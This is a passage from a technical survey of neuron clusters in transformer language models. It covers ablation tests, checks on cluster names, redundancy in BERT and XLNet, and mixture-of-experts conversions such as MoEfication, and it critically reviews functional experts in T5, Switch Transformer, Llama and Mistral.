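| *noir* | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 4 (from *cat*) |
| *cat* | 4 | 0 | 2.5 | 4 (from *7*) |

On *noir*, zero ablation changes nothing and resampling has the largest effect. On *cat*, it is the other way round. A researcher could therefore call the neuron necessary or unnecessary for either token, depending on the method.

Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling test different things. Zero ablation removes everything the neuron contributes, including any constant part. If a neuron's activation is always 5, later layers may rely on that constant, so zeroing it can seriously harm the model's performance even though the neuron carries no information about the text. Mean ablation keeps the constant part and removes only the variation, but the mean may be a value the neuron never takes, for example if its activation is always either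 3 or −3. Resampling uses realistic values, but it can insert false information, for example by giving a French sentence the activations of an English one. Taking all the values for a group from the same input at least keeps them consistent with each other.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, measured how much this matters. They replaced the activations of a random half of Mistral 7B's attention neurons and recorded how often the model's top prediction was the correct next token:

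| Replacement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.1% |
| Most common value | 51.3% |
| Mean | 49.7% |
| Zero | 48.0% |
| Resampled | 17.9% to 27.0% |

The resampled values came from random characters, random tokens or generated text, which is harsher than using values from a similar prompt. Attention neurons also tend to be centred on zero, so zero and mean ablation should give nearly the same results for them. Feed-forward neurons may behave differently. Still, a cluster that looks necessary only under resampling needs a second check. Reporting both mean and zero ablation is a sensible minimum.

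A group like the six *an* neurons can be necessary even though no single member is. Suppose the right word would score 2 below its only rival without the six neurons, and each neuron adds 1 to its score. With all six, the right word leads by 4, and the model gives it a probability of 0.98. Removing one neuron cuts the lead to 3 and the probability to 0.95, a KL divergence of about 0.01. Removing all six lowers the probability to 0.12 and raises the divergence to 2.0. Each neuron contributes equally, but the probability barely changes until several are removed. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting".

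Testing neurons one at a time would therefore miss the group. Conversely, one important neuron can make a whole cluster look necessary. Ablating random subsets of increasing size reveals both cases. So does comparing the cluster with the same number of neurons picked individually for their selectivity, as Zhang and colleagues do in T5. If ablating the cluster does no more damage than ablating those neurons, grouping has added nothing. A researcher should also ablate the cluster on unrelated texts, because if this damages every prediction, the cluster is necessary but not for any particular function.

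### Sufficiency

For sufficiency, Shilov and colleagues require a KL divergence of at most 0.2 when they ablate the other neurons in the tested layers. On its own, this test is easy to pass on many prompts. If a model would make the same prediction without any of the neurons in a layer, every group in that layer is sufficient, including an empty one.

Shilov and colleagues therefore add a third condition, layer necessity, which requires that ablating all the neurons in the tested layers, including the cluster, shifts the prediction by at least 0.7. In both this test and the sufficiency test, they exempt the few neurons that are influential on a large share of prompts, so the layer test also checks that those neurons can't preserve the prediction by themselves.

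Ablating the six *an* neurons alone gave a median divergence of 4.99, but ablating all the other neurons in the six layers as well gave only 3.15. A plausible explanation is that some of those other neurons favour words that don't fit after *an*, and have more influence once the *an* neurons are ablated. Divergences therefore aren't additive, and dividing one by another doesn't give a group's share of the total effect.

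Shilov and colleagues also try every consecutive run in a group's list of layers, which means 78 attempts per prompt for a group spanning 12 layers. With this many attempts, some groups will pass by luck, so random groups should get the same number. Even a pass that isn't due to luck applies only to the tested layers, because attention and all the other feed-forward layers keep working normally.

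### Checking a cluster's name

Once a cluster has passed some of these tests, a person or a language model usually names it by reading the texts that activate it most. These texts can mislead because they cover a tiny part of the cluster's activity and depend on the corpus. A reader can also find a theme in almost any short list. If the top 20 texts are all French legal contracts, the names "French", "law" and "contracts" fit equally well.

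Cluster names can also be several steps removed from the activations. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes how the interpretability platform Transluce produces them. For each neuron, a language model proposes descriptions based on the texts that activate it most, and the platform keeps the one that best predicts the neuron's activations. The platform then groups neurons by the similarity of their descriptions. Another language model writes a title for each group from those descriptions, and no step checks the title against activations. The platform also rates each group for similarity from 1 to 7, but it bases the rating on the descriptions, which may sound alike even if the neurons rarely fire together.

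A better method scores the name on unseen texts:

1. Write the name using one set of documents.
2. Draw new texts at random, and add some near misses, such as Spanish contracts and French poems.
3. Ask a person or a model who sees only the name to predict which texts will activate the cluster.
4. Compare the predictions with the cluster's real activity, for example the average of its neurons' standardised activations.

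Suppose 100 of 1,000 new texts are French, and the cluster is active on 50 texts, of which 45 are French. The name "French" fits 90% of the active texts, but the cluster is active on only 45% of the French texts. The name is therefore too broad, even if all the cluster's top examples are French. A test set containing only unrelated texts and the texts that activate the cluster most strongly would have hidden this. The same predictions should also be checked against each neuron separately, in case one or two neurons account for the whole score.

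The score also needs a baseline, such as the scores of names given to matched random groups. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) scored automatic explanations of sparse autoencoder features from both kinds of transformer. In many settings, the two sets of features scored about the same. *SAEBench* also found only a slight advantage for the trained model. Both results concern sparse autoencoder features, but the same caution applies to clusters of neurons. An accurate name lets us predict when a cluster is active, which can be easy even in a model that has learned nothing.

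## Using clusters to remove duplicate neurons and split layers into experts

Removing duplicate neurons and splitting layers into experts can both be judged by whether the model stays accurate. But it can stay accurate for reasons that have little to do with the clusters, so these results are hard to interpret without comparing them to results from randomly chosen neurons.

### Dropping correlated units from BERT and XLNet

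Dalvi and colleagues wanted to know how much of the information inside a transformer is repeated. They studied BERT and XLNet, two language models of similar size with different training objectives. Each has 9,984 of the between-block units described earlier: 768 for each of the 12 blocks, plus 768 for the embeddings that enter the first block. The experiment had four steps:

1. Cluster the units by absolute correlation, without using any task labels.
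2. Pick one unit at random from each cluster.
3. Train a simple classifier that sees only those units, for each of 11 language tasks, such as tagging parts of speech and judging sentiment.
4. Compare its score with that of a classifier that sees all 9,984 units.

A higher distance threshold gives larger clusters and so keeps fewer units. These are the averages for BERT over the 11 tasks:

| Threshold | Units kept | Score |
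|---|---|---|
| No clustering | 9,984 | 88.3 |
| 0.3 | 4,935 | 88.3 |
| 0.5 | 2,800 | 88.2 |
| 0.7 | 1,488 | 88.2 |
| 0.8 | 1,050 | 86.7 |
| 0.9 | 659 | 72.5 |

At a threshold of 0.7, removing 85% of the units lowered the classifiers' scores by an average of 0.1 points. Scores for judging how similar two sentences are fell from 89.5 to 87.8, while those for a detailed kind of grammatical tagging rose from 89.8 to 91.6, perhaps because a classifier with fewer inputs overfits less. For XLNet, Dalvi and colleagues report that 92% of the units were unnecessary at this threshold, but that figure averages only the four tagging tasks. Over all 11 tasks, it is about 85%, the same as for BERT.

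The experiment removes the units only from the classifier's input. BERT still computes all of them, and its later layers still use them, so the experiment doesn't show that 85% of the network could be deleted.

It also isn't clear how much the clustering contributes. Dalvi and colleagues trained classifiers on individual layers, and those using only BERT's last layer averaged 87.9 over the same 11 tasks. That is 0.3 points below the clustered set, with 768 units instead of 1,488 and no clustering. Random subsets of 1,488 units would be the natural control, and they might do nearly as well if the information is repeated this widely.

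Far fewer units can be enough for a given task. When Dalvi and colleagues ranked units by their usefulness to a classifier, the top 30 gave 88.4% accuracy on sentiment, compared with 90.6% for all units, and the top ten gave 90.8% on spotting duplicate questions, compared with 91.2%. For part-of-speech tagging, they combined the methods: they kept only the embeddings and the first two blocks, dropped correlated units, and then selected the 300 most useful. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.9%. Units selected this way are together sufficient for the classifier but need not resemble each other, and a ranking that avoids repetition will tend to pick units from different clusters.

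Few clusters spanned many layers. At the strict threshold of 0.3, about 95% of clusters contained units from a single layer or adjacent layers. Much of the similarity between adjacent layers probably comes from the architecture, because each block adds its results to the vector it receives. For example, entry 300 after a block is entry 300 before it plus a change, apart from some rescaling.

The number of clusters supports this explanation. On the tagging tasks, BERT's units formed between 789 and 795 clusters at a threshold of 0.7, and between 748 and 764 at 0.8. Both ranges are close to 768, the number we would expect if each cluster followed one entry of the vector through all the layers. Feed-forward neurons have no such link to a particular neuron in the next layer, so these results are weak evidence about whether their clusters would cross layers.

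### Neurons that recur across training runs

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* looks for matching neurons across five GPT-2 models, each trained from a different random seed. The study ran 100 million tokens through the models and computed the Pearson correlation between every neuron in the first model and every neuron in the other four. Neuron $i$'s score is

$$\varrho_i=\frac14\sum_{m}\left(\max_j r_{ij}^{(m)}-\max_j \bar r_{ij}^{(m)}\right)$$

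where $m$ runs over the other four models, $r_{ij}^{(m)}$ is the correlation with neuron $j$ of model $m$, and $\bar r_{ij}^{(m)}$ is the correlation with a random mixture of neurons from one of that model's layers. The study calls a neuron universal if its score exceeds 0.5, while acknowledging that no principled threshold exists.

By this standard, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT2-medium (about 1.3%) were universal. The share was similar in Pythia-160M, a model from another family, and higher in GPT2-small, at 4.16%. Neurons with a close match in one model usually had a close match in all four, and the matches were usually at similar depths.

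Most neurons therefore have no close counterpart even in a model that differs only in its random seed, so we can't check a cluster by looking for the same neurons in another training run. The cluster's function might still recur, spread over a different set of neurons, but matching neurons one at a time would not detect that.

The universal neurons are mostly easy to interpret. Some fire on a particular letter, some when the previous token contains a comma, and others on medical text. Many also have near-duplicates within their own model. The study found 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text, and several that respond to the word "on". But the weights of these near-duplicates are rarely close to identical. Some of the "on" neurons also differ in how they respond to "on" as a whole word and as part of a longer one.

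Weight decay, a training penalty on the squared size of the weights, may explain why a model uses several neurons for one pattern when a single neuron with a longer output vector could do the job. A neuron with input weights $k$ and output vector $v$ incurs a penalty proportional to $\|k\|^2+\|v\|^2$. Two copies with half the output vector each have the same total effect and a penalty proportional to $2\|k\|^2+\tfrac12\|v\|^2$. The copies have a lower penalty only if $\|v\|^2>2\|k\|^2$, so weight decay favours duplication for some neurons and discourages it for others.

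Because so few neurons have nearly identical weights, the study leans towards two other explanations. The neurons may all respond to the same common pattern, while each also responds to different rare ones. Or they may all estimate the same thing with separate errors, which partly cancel when later layers add up their outputs.

### Why a duplicate is not yet a functional group

A cluster of exact copies is one neuron counted several times, so finding it shows that neurons are redundant, but not how different neurons work together.

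Inexact copies are harder to remove safely. Suppose four neurons estimate how likely the next word is to be a year. Each activation is the correct signal, with a variance of 1, plus an independent error that also has a variance of 1. Any two of them then have a correlation of 0.5, which is a distance of 0.5, so a distance threshold of 0.7 would put all four in one cluster. Averaging the four gives an error variance of 0.25, but keeping one and discarding the other three as duplicates would raise it to 1. This might not affect a classifier that only needs a rough estimate, but it could make the model's own predictions worse.

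Neurons that are active in the same places can also have opposite effects. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* found "prediction" neurons that make a set of tokens more likely, such as years between 1700 and 2050, and "suppression" neurons that make a similar set less likely. The suppression neurons, which are mostly in later layers, fired far more often when the next token belonged to the set. A plausible reason is that they fire when a year is likely but not certain.

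A prediction neuron and a suppression neuron for years could therefore end up in the same activation cluster. Removing either as a duplicate of the other would be a mistake, because the first raises the probability of a year and the second lowers it. They might well form a functional group that gives years the right probability, but that group would need both kinds of neuron.

### Sparse activation in T5

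Splitting a layer into experts depends on a different property: on any one token, most neurons do nothing. In *MoEfication*, Zhang and colleagues measured this in four sizes of T5, a transformer with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. These are the average percentages of neurons active on an input, before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on MNLI, the task of judging how one sentence relates to another:

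| Model | Parameters | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | 60 million | 4.18 | 5.59 |
| T5-Base | 200 million | 2.85 | 3.25 |
| T5-Large | 700 million | 2.17 | 2.44 |
| T5-XLarge | 3 billion | 1.52 | 2.45 |

About half the neurons are active in a model with random weights, so training must produce the sparsity. Larger models were generally sparser, though fine-tuning on MNLI removed the difference between the two largest.

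Unlike these T5 models, BERT uses GELU, so Zhang and colleagues replaced GELU with ReLU and trained the model for another 400 steps. Accuracy on sentiment fell slightly, from 93.5% to 93.1%, and over 80% of inputs then activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

### How MoEfication builds and chooses experts

*MoEfication* turns this sparsity into faster computation in six steps:

1. Run the training examples for a task through the model and record the activations in each layer.
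2. For every pair of neurons in the layer, compute the co-activation sum $c_{ij}=\sum_x a_i(x)\,a_j(x)$ over all inputs $x$.
3. Treat these sums as edge weights and partition the graph into equal parts. In T5-Large, the 4,096 neurons of each layer form 128 experts of 32 neurons.
4. Reorder the neurons so that each expert is a contiguous block.
5. Train a small network, called a router, to predict which experts each input needs.
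6. For each new input, run only the experts with the highest predicted scores.

The router's target is the total activation in each expert $e$:

$$s_e(x)=\sum_{i\in e}a_i(x)$$

Each layer has its own router, a two-layer network that takes a few minutes to train. In T5-Large, the router needs about 147,000 multiplications per token, compared with 8.4 million for the full feed-forward layer. On the sentiment task, the routers were about 80% accurate in the encoder and 70% in the decoder.

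Zhang and colleagues also tested an ideal router, which computes every activation, adds them up within each expert, and picks the experts with the highest totals. It saves no time, because it has to run the whole layer first. They used it to show how well a set of experts could perform if the router made no prediction errors.

Running only a quarter of the feed-forward neurons made T5-Large almost twice as fast on a CPU but only 1.2 times as fast on a GPU. Running a fifth of them lowered its average score over ten tasks by 1.5 points. Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned the output vectors to compensate for the missing neurons, which reduced the drop to 0.3 points.

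### How well random experts do

The next table extends the earlier comparison of expert groupings in T5-Large to four routers, again with 20% of the feed-forward neurons in use. The scores are for MNLI, where the original model reaches 89.5 and guessing among the three answers would give about 33. The simplest router represents each expert by the input weights of one of its neurons, picked at random.

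| Neurons grouped by | One neuron | Average weights | Trained router | Ideal router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 36.3 | 75.9 | 84.1 | 87.3 |
| Input weights | 36.4 | 66.3 | 87.5 | 88.8 |
| Co-activation | 68.5 | 81.4 | 87.5 | 89.1 |

With an ideal router, experts made of random neurons reach 87.3, only 2.2 points below the original model. Since random groups perform this well, high accuracy with a fifth of the neurons is not evidence that the layer divides into functional groups, although Zhang and colleagues interpret their results that way.

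Random experts do so well largely because 20% of a layer is a lot to run when so few of its neurons are active. On MNLI, an average input activates about 100 of a layer's 4,096 neurons. If these are scattered at random over 128 experts, about 58 experts will have none. The model can run 26 experts, and the 26 with the most active neurons will contain about 56 of the 100. The ideal router should capture an even larger share of the total activation, because it favours experts with strongly active neurons. With perfect clustering, all 100 active neurons would fit into four experts.

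A budget of 5% would be a much harder test, because random experts would miss most of the active neurons while perfect clusters would still contain all of them. Zhang and colleagues compared the three groupings only at 20%, though they tried smaller budgets with co-activation experts. With 10% of its neurons, T5-XLarge kept nearly 98% of its original score on MNLI.

Grouping by co-activation helps even at 20%. With the ideal router, it recovers 1.8 of the 2.2 points that random experts lose. This gain is probably not sampling noise, since MNLI's development set has 9,815 examples, which gives each score a standard error of about 0.3 points. On SST-2, the sentiment task, the corresponding scores were 96.3 and 95.9, a difference of three or four of the set's 872 sentences.

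Clustering also makes it easier to predict which experts an input needs. When the trained router replaces the ideal one, performance drops by 3.2 points with random experts, but only 1.6 with co-activation experts and 1.3 with weight-based experts. This makes sense if the neurons in a cluster tend to become active together, because the router can learn one condition for the whole expert. For a random expert, it has to learn when any of 32 unrelated neurons will fire.

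The single-neuron router, which uses one random neuron from each expert, reaches 68.5 with co-activation experts but is close to guessing with the other two groupings. It looks as if any neuron in a co-activation expert can stand in for the rest.

However, much of this could have a simpler explanation. The co-activation sum is largest for neurons that fire often and strongly, so the partition may collect those neurons in a few experts. A router that always picked those experts would then do fairly well, even if the neurons within each of the other experts were unrelated. Zhang and colleagues did find that T5-Small used its experts very unevenly on the sentiment task. Some experts ran on more than 80% of inputs and others on fewer than 10%, whereas even use would have meant 20% for each.

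One way to check this would be to sort a layer's neurons by average activation and cut the sorted list into blocks of 32. If those blocks scored about as well as the co-activation experts, then co-activation would work mostly because it separates neurons with high average activation from those with low average activation. *MoEfication* doesn't include this baseline.

Zhang and colleagues also examined which inputs the router sends to each expert in the last encoder layer of T5-Small. For the least used experts, these inputs were much more similar to each other than to other experts' inputs, but for the most used experts there was little difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the rarely used experts may serve particular domains or tasks.

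Some of this similarity is unavoidable. The router chooses experts based on the input vector, so the inputs it sends to a rarely used expert must have something in common. Even for a random direction in the input space, the 10% of inputs that point most strongly along it are more alike than inputs in general. Determining whether the experts match functions that people can label requires separate evidence.

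The accuracy scores also measure 26 experts per layer together, about 830 neurons, so they show that this selection is nearly sufficient for the right answer but not what any one expert contributes. A researcher testing whether an expert has a function of its own would have to ablate it on inputs where it is active and see which predictions change, because skipping an expert whose neurons are all inactive is harmless by definition.

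### Newer conversions of gated models

The activations of gated neurons are rarely exactly zero, so skipping these neurons usually changes the output a little. *Exploiting Activation Sparsity with Dense to Dynamic-k Mixture-of-Experts Conversion* (2023) adapts the weight-based version of *MoEfication* by clustering only the gate weights. It then splits the other two weight matrices using the same neuron groups.

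Pei et al. and Zhao et al. use activations instead. Both first put the most active neurons of each layer into shared experts, which run on every token. They then divide the remaining neurons into equal-sized routed experts, which run only when the router selects them. Both build the router without training it. Pei et al. use the statistics of representative neurons, while Zhao et al. average the gate weights of each expert's neurons.

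Zhao and colleagues split each layer into 64 blocks and vary the number of shared ones. They call a neuron specialised if the standard deviation of its average activity across tasks is more than 0.6 times the mean. If a fraction $r$ of a layer's neurons are specialised, the fraction that goes into shared experts is

$$\alpha=0.7-0.5\,r$$

They then fill the shared experts with the neurons that have the highest average activation, and apply balanced k-means to the gate activations of the rest. If 40% of the neurons are specialised, $\alpha$ is 0.5, so 32 blocks are shared and 32 are routed. When the model skips a quarter of the neurons, it runs the 32 shared blocks and 16 of the routed blocks, for a total of 48.

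In a layer with no specialised neurons, 45 blocks are shared and the router picks only three of the remaining 19. The clustering then hardly matters, because 45 of the 48 blocks that run are the same for every input. A good benchmark score could mostly reflect the choice of shared neurons.

Zhao and colleagues report average scores on five benchmarks for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, without any further training:

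| Method | Share of neurons skipped or removed | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 72.8 | 75.2 |
| Neurons chosen one by one | Half | 68.2 | 72.9 |
| Zhao and colleagues' experts | A quarter | 60.4 | 67.0 |
| Pei and colleagues' experts | A quarter | 57.2 | not tested |
| LLM-Pruner (permanent removal) | A quarter | 48.2 | 65.0 |

The comparison has no random split, so we can't tell how much the clustering contributes. Zhao and colleagues' 3.2-point lead over Pei and colleagues on Llama-3-8B doesn't settle this either, because the two methods differ in the texts they use, how they measure activation and how many neurons they share, as well as in their clusters.

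Skipping half the neurons, chosen one by one by the strength of their gates, lowers Llama-3-8B's score by 4.6 points, while skipping just a quarter of the neurons in whole experts lowers it by 12.4. If neurons came in natural blocks that switched on and off together, choosing whole blocks should work nearly as well as choosing individual neurons.

The experts in Llama-3-8B may be a poor match for how its neurons fire. At 224 neurons each, they are seven times as large as those in *MoEfication*, and making them all the same size forces some unrelated neurons together. Poor routing may also contribute. The one-by-one method uses each neuron's real gate value, whereas the expert router relies on an estimate from averaged weights. In T5-Large, a router based on averaged weights scored 81.4 on MNLI with co-activation experts, against 89.1 for the ideal router, so routing alone could account for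 a large part of the loss.

Another of Zhao and colleagues' results suggests that routing errors lower performance. Scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam benchmark, were highest with 64 or 128 experts per layer and fell with more. Smaller experts shouldn't lower scores with an ideal router, because if we split every expert in two, it could still select both halves whenever that was best. But a real router has more chances to select the wrong experts when there are more of them.

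Zhao and colleagues also trained their converted model further and compared it with a random initialisation and with Llama-MoE, an earlier conversion method. Over the first 5,000 steps, or about 20 billion tokens, their model had a lower training loss than either. Their conversion is therefore a better starting point for training, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the clusters, because the activations also determine the shared experts and the initial router.

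They continued training a model converted from Qwen2.5-7B for 200 billion tokens. The resulting model used a quarter of its feed-forward neurons per token and averaged 63.5 on eight benchmarks, compared with 72.5 for the original. The score is useful for judging efficiency, but it is poor evidence about the original clusters, because after so much training the experts may no longer do what their neurons did in the original model.

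A direct test for gated models would keep the shared experts fixed, shuffle the other neurons among the routed experts, and rebuild the averaged-weight router to match. It would run the same benchmarks on the original and shuffled models, then repeat the comparison with an ideal router. If shuffling lowered scores sharply even with the ideal router, that would mean the clusters group neurons that do fire together. If scores dropped only with the averaged-weight router, the clusters would mainly help by making routing easier.

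## Do the clusters match known functions?

Identifying what a single expert does requires a list of functions and a measure of how closely each neuron's activity follows each one, because benchmark scores don't reveal this. In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang and colleagues compiled such a list and checked whether neurons selective for the same function belong to the same expert.

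### Scoring neurons on 576 narrow functions

Each of the 576 "sub-functions" is a yes-or-no question about a text. For 529 of them, the question is which of two senses a word has in a sentence, with 100 sentences per sense. For another 39, it is whether a factual statement is true, with one sub-function for each type of relation. The false statements are true ones with the subject or object replaced. The last eight come from GLUE, a collection of standard language tasks such as judging sentiment or recognising that two questions mean the same thing.

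To score a neuron on a sub-function, Zhang and colleagues sort the texts by the neuron's activation, highest first. At each positive text, they note what fraction of the texts so far are positive. The mean of these fractions is the neuron's average precision. If three positive and three negative texts are ordered +, +, −, +, −, −, the fractions are 1, 1 and 3/4, and the average precision is 0.92. They also score the reversed order and keep the higher number, so the result ranges from 0.5 for a useless neuron to 1 for a perfect one.

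A neuron that is inactive on the positive texts can be as selective as one that activates on them. The two would never activate together, so even a model with well-defined functions could have its selective neurons spread over several activation clusters.

For each sub-function, the top 1% of neurons in a layer count as selective. Two unrelated sets of that size should overlap by about 1% by chance, and in untrained models they did. In trained models, sub-functions of the same kind shared many more neurons than sub-functions of different kinds. But the neurons selective for facts and those selective for tasks also overlapped by more than chance, so some neurons are useful for very different things.

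### Do selective neurons share an expert?

The test covers the encoders of two models, Switch Transformer and T5. Switch Transformer resembles T5, but every second block has 16 separate feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one, and a router sends each token to one of them. The model has these experts from the start of training. T5 has ordinary feed-forward layers. After training, Zhang and colleagues used *MoEfication* to divide each layer into 16 experts without changing how the model computes.

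For each expert, they added up its selective neurons over all the sub-functions of one kind. They called the expert functional if an approximate hypergeometric test gave a probability below 1 in 1,000 of a total that high arising by chance. For each kind of function, the table gives the share of experts that pass and the degree, which is the number of selective neurons in the passing experts divided by the number expected from an even spread. A degree of 2 means twice as many. If no expert passes, the degree counts as zero.

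| Model and grouping | Word senses: share | Word senses: degree | Facts: share | Facts: degree | Tasks: share | Tasks: degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, untrained, random | 0.016 | 0.257 | 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.001 | 0.017 |
| T5, trained, random | 0.252 | 1.203 | 0.061 | 1.031 | 0.007 | 0.221 |
| Switch, untrained, random | 0.002 | 0.037 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.001 | 0.018 |
| Switch, trained, random | 0.226 | 1.038 | 0.052 | 0.652 | 0.003 | 0.066 |
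| Switch, trained, own experts | 0.354 | 1.490 | 0.260 | 1.560 | 0.219 | 1.604 |

In T5 too, a larger share of the experts passed than of the random groups, and for tasks the degree was 3.276.

A random group should pass one time in 1,000, but in trained T5 a quarter of them pass for word senses, because the test treats the sub-functions as independent when they share neurons. Suppose any two of $M$ sub-functions share a fraction $o$ of their selective neurons. The variance of a random group's total is then larger than the test assumes by a factor of

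$$1+(M-1)\,\frac{o-0.01}{0.99}$$

With an overlap of 5% and 529 word senses, the factor is about 22, so the typical deviation is 4.7 times as large as the test assumes. Under a normal approximation, about 26% of random groups would pass. With the same overlap and only eight tasks, the factor is 1.28, and about 0.3% would pass. The actual pass rates, 25.2% and 0.7%, are close to these estimates. The baseline for word senses is high mostly because there are so many of them, and it would be high even if they overlapped no more than the tasks do.

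Random groups pass the test for word senses 22.6% of the time, which makes the 35.4% for Switch Transformer's experts less impressive. For tasks, the experts pass 21.9% of the time and random groups only 0.3%, which is strong evidence that the experts concentrate selective neurons.

An appendix to the paper has a better version of the test. It examines each sub-function separately, so overlap between sub-functions can't inflate the totals. These are the shares of experts that pass, averaged over the sub-functions of each kind:

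| Grouping | Word senses | Facts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, either model | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| T5 experts | 0.030 | 0.038 | 0.039 |
| Switch experts | 0.138 | 0.101 | 0.124 |

Random groups now pass exactly as often as expected, and the real experts pass at least 30 times as often, so the concentration also holds for word senses. But a share of 0.039 in a layer of 16 experts is only about 0.6 experts, so for a typical task many layers of T5 have no functional expert. The higher shares in Switch Transformer may partly reflect its size. Each of its experts is a full feed-forward network, and a weaker concentration is enough to pass when an expert has more neurons.

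The degree also indicates how pure these experts are. An even spread would give each expert in T5 a sixteenth of its layer's selective neurons, so a functional expert with a degree of 3.3 for tasks holds about a fifth of them. But selective neurons make up only 1% of the layer, so about 3.3% of the neurons in that expert are selective for a typical task. Calling it "the task expert" would ignore most of its neurons. The one-fifth and 3.3% figures could be somewhat higher in layers that have a functional expert, if the average degree includes zeros from layers that don't.

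Comparing the experts with random groups also doesn't rule out an explanation based on firing frequency. A neuron that is silent on nearly all of the texts has similar activations on positive and negative ones, so the top 1% will mostly be neurons that fire fairly often. If a partition puts frequently active neurons together, as partitions based on co-activation sums tend to do, it will concentrate selective neurons for almost any function. Random groups matched to the experts by firing frequency would show whether the concentration reflects function or firing frequency.

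### Activations or weights?

Zhang and colleagues don't specify how they grouped T5's neurons into experts, a detail that matters a great deal for clustering by activation similarity. They write that they used "the same method" as *MoEfication*, but that paper groups neurons in two ways, by co-activation and by input weights. Its main T5 results use co-activation, while the worked T5 example in its source code uses input weights.

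If the experts came from co-activations, the enrichment partly follows from the clustering method, as it does for any clusters made from activations. If they came from weights, the clustering used no text, so the match with labelled functions is more informative, but it is evidence about weight clustering. It may not apply to activation clusters, because the two kinds of expert could contain different neurons even though they performed about equally well.

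The experts in Switch Transformer came from neither method, since the architecture fixed them before training. The study is good evidence that some ways of dividing a transformer's neurons match labelled functions, but we can't count it as a test of activation clustering without knowing which method produced the T5 experts.

### Disturbing the experts

Enrichment shows only correlation, so Zhang and colleagues also perturbed the experts. They used 96 smaller experts per layer in T5 and ranked them by how well their neurons predicted the labels of four GLUE datasets. They added random noise with a variance of 4 to the activations of the top experts in the last four layers, and measured accuracy on those four datasets and five others.

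Disturbing 10% of the experts in these layers, or about 3% of all experts in the encoder, reduced average accuracy by nearly 30% and left the model no better than guessing. The comparison was disturbing the same number of neurons chosen individually for their scores on the four datasets. Disturbing experts did more damage than this only when the proportion disturbed was above 6%, and this held on the five new datasets as well as the original four.

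Zhang and colleagues conclude that neurons in an expert cooperate. It is a striking result in one respect, because the individually chosen neurons had higher scores by construction, and yet noise in them did less harm. Cooperation would explain that, but so might the kind of noise they used. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the noise added to neuron $i$, independent of the others, and $v_i$ the neuron's output vector. The expected squared size of the disturbance to the layer's output is

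$$\mathbb{E}\Big\|\sum_i \varepsilon_i v_i\Big\|^2=4\sum_i\|v_i\|^2$$

This formula doesn't include the neurons' activations, so noise in a silent neuron disturbs the output as much as noise in an active one with an output vector of the same length. An expert could therefore look important even if the model hardly uses it on that input, because its neurons' output vectors are long or point in a direction to which later layers are sensitive. Zero or mean ablation would avoid this problem. The comparison also lacks experts picked at random, so it is unclear whether the damage comes from the function of the chosen experts or from disturbing any whole expert.

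The damage to the five new datasets shows that the ranking generalises, but also that the chosen experts aren't specific to the tasks used to select them. They might do something that all nine datasets require, such as reading the task format.

For Switch Transformer, Zhang and colleagues limited the router in the last four layers to certain experts and then fine-tuned the model on 128 examples per task. The average score over seven tasks was 74.45 with only the functional experts, 72.78 with an equal number of non-functional experts, and 73.23 with all the experts. The functional experts did better than the non-functional ones on every task, but nearly half of the total difference comes from MNLI, where the scores were 56.24 and 50.94. Removing the functional experts lowered the average by less than half a point, so they are not necessary for these tasks, at least when the model gets a little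 training to adapt.

### Groups that settle early in training

Zhang and colleagues also trained a T5 and a Switch Transformer from scratch for 200,000 steps and saved each model every 5,000 steps. For each sub-function, they ranked the experts by the average score of their neurons and compared the ranking with the one from the previous save. The rank correlation reached 0.9 after about 15% of training. For rankings of single neurons, it did not reach 0.9 until about 75%. They conclude that a transformer first forms a coarse modular structure and that the functions of individual neurons settle later.

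Averages are steadier than the numbers that go into them, which could explain part of this gap. Zhang and colleagues checked by ranking random groups of neurons too, and these settled more slowly than the experts. The control is a good one, but it rules out less than it seems to. Suppose that 10% of the variation in neurons' scores comes from a component that all neurons in an expert share and 90% is individual, and that each neuron's score also changes between saves by a random amount with as much variance as the scores themselves. The correlation between saves is then:

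| What is ranked | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Single neurons | 0.50 |
| Random groups of 200 | 0.50 |
| Experts of 200 | 0.95 |

Averaging over a random group shrinks the differences between groups as much as it shrinks the changes, so it gives no advantage. In an expert, averaging preserves the component that the neurons share. Experts will therefore settle faster than individual neurons whenever their neurons have a little in common, even if the model learns both at the same time.

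Two further details weaken the claim about order. Zhang and colleagues took the T5 experts from the final model, so they followed groups picked with hindsight. They also compared each save only with the previous one, which can hide gradual drift. There are 34 more saves after the 15% mark, and if each change were independent of the others, a correlation of 0.9 between consecutive saves would leave only about 0.03 between the 15% save and the last. The correlations kept rising, so the real drift must be much smaller, but comparing each save with the final model would have measured it directly.

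The share of functional experts rose quickly in both models and then stayed roughly level, although it swung widely in Switch Transformer at around 20,000 steps. Selective neurons therefore become concentrated in experts early in training.

In the lowest expert layer of Switch Transformer, sub-functions about similar words tended to rely on the same experts, but in the highest layers this tendency was close to zero by the end of training. Word-sense labels may therefore suit the early layers much better than the late ones, where an expert could have a clear function that none of the 529 word pairs would reveal.

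### Seven capabilities in Llama and Mistral

Xiao and colleagues studied the same question in larger models with gated neurons, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. They took 1,000 conversations for each of seven capabilities: coding, mathematics, linguistic analysis, factual knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. They kept only conversations that needed just one of the seven. A neuron's score for a capability is again its average precision, here computed from its mean absolute activation on each conversation.

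In most layers, the best neurons for coding, mathematics and translation scored above 0.8. With seven equally common capabilities, an unrelated neuron would score about 0.14 by chance. Scores fell steeply after the best few neurons, and the average neuron scored no better than chance.

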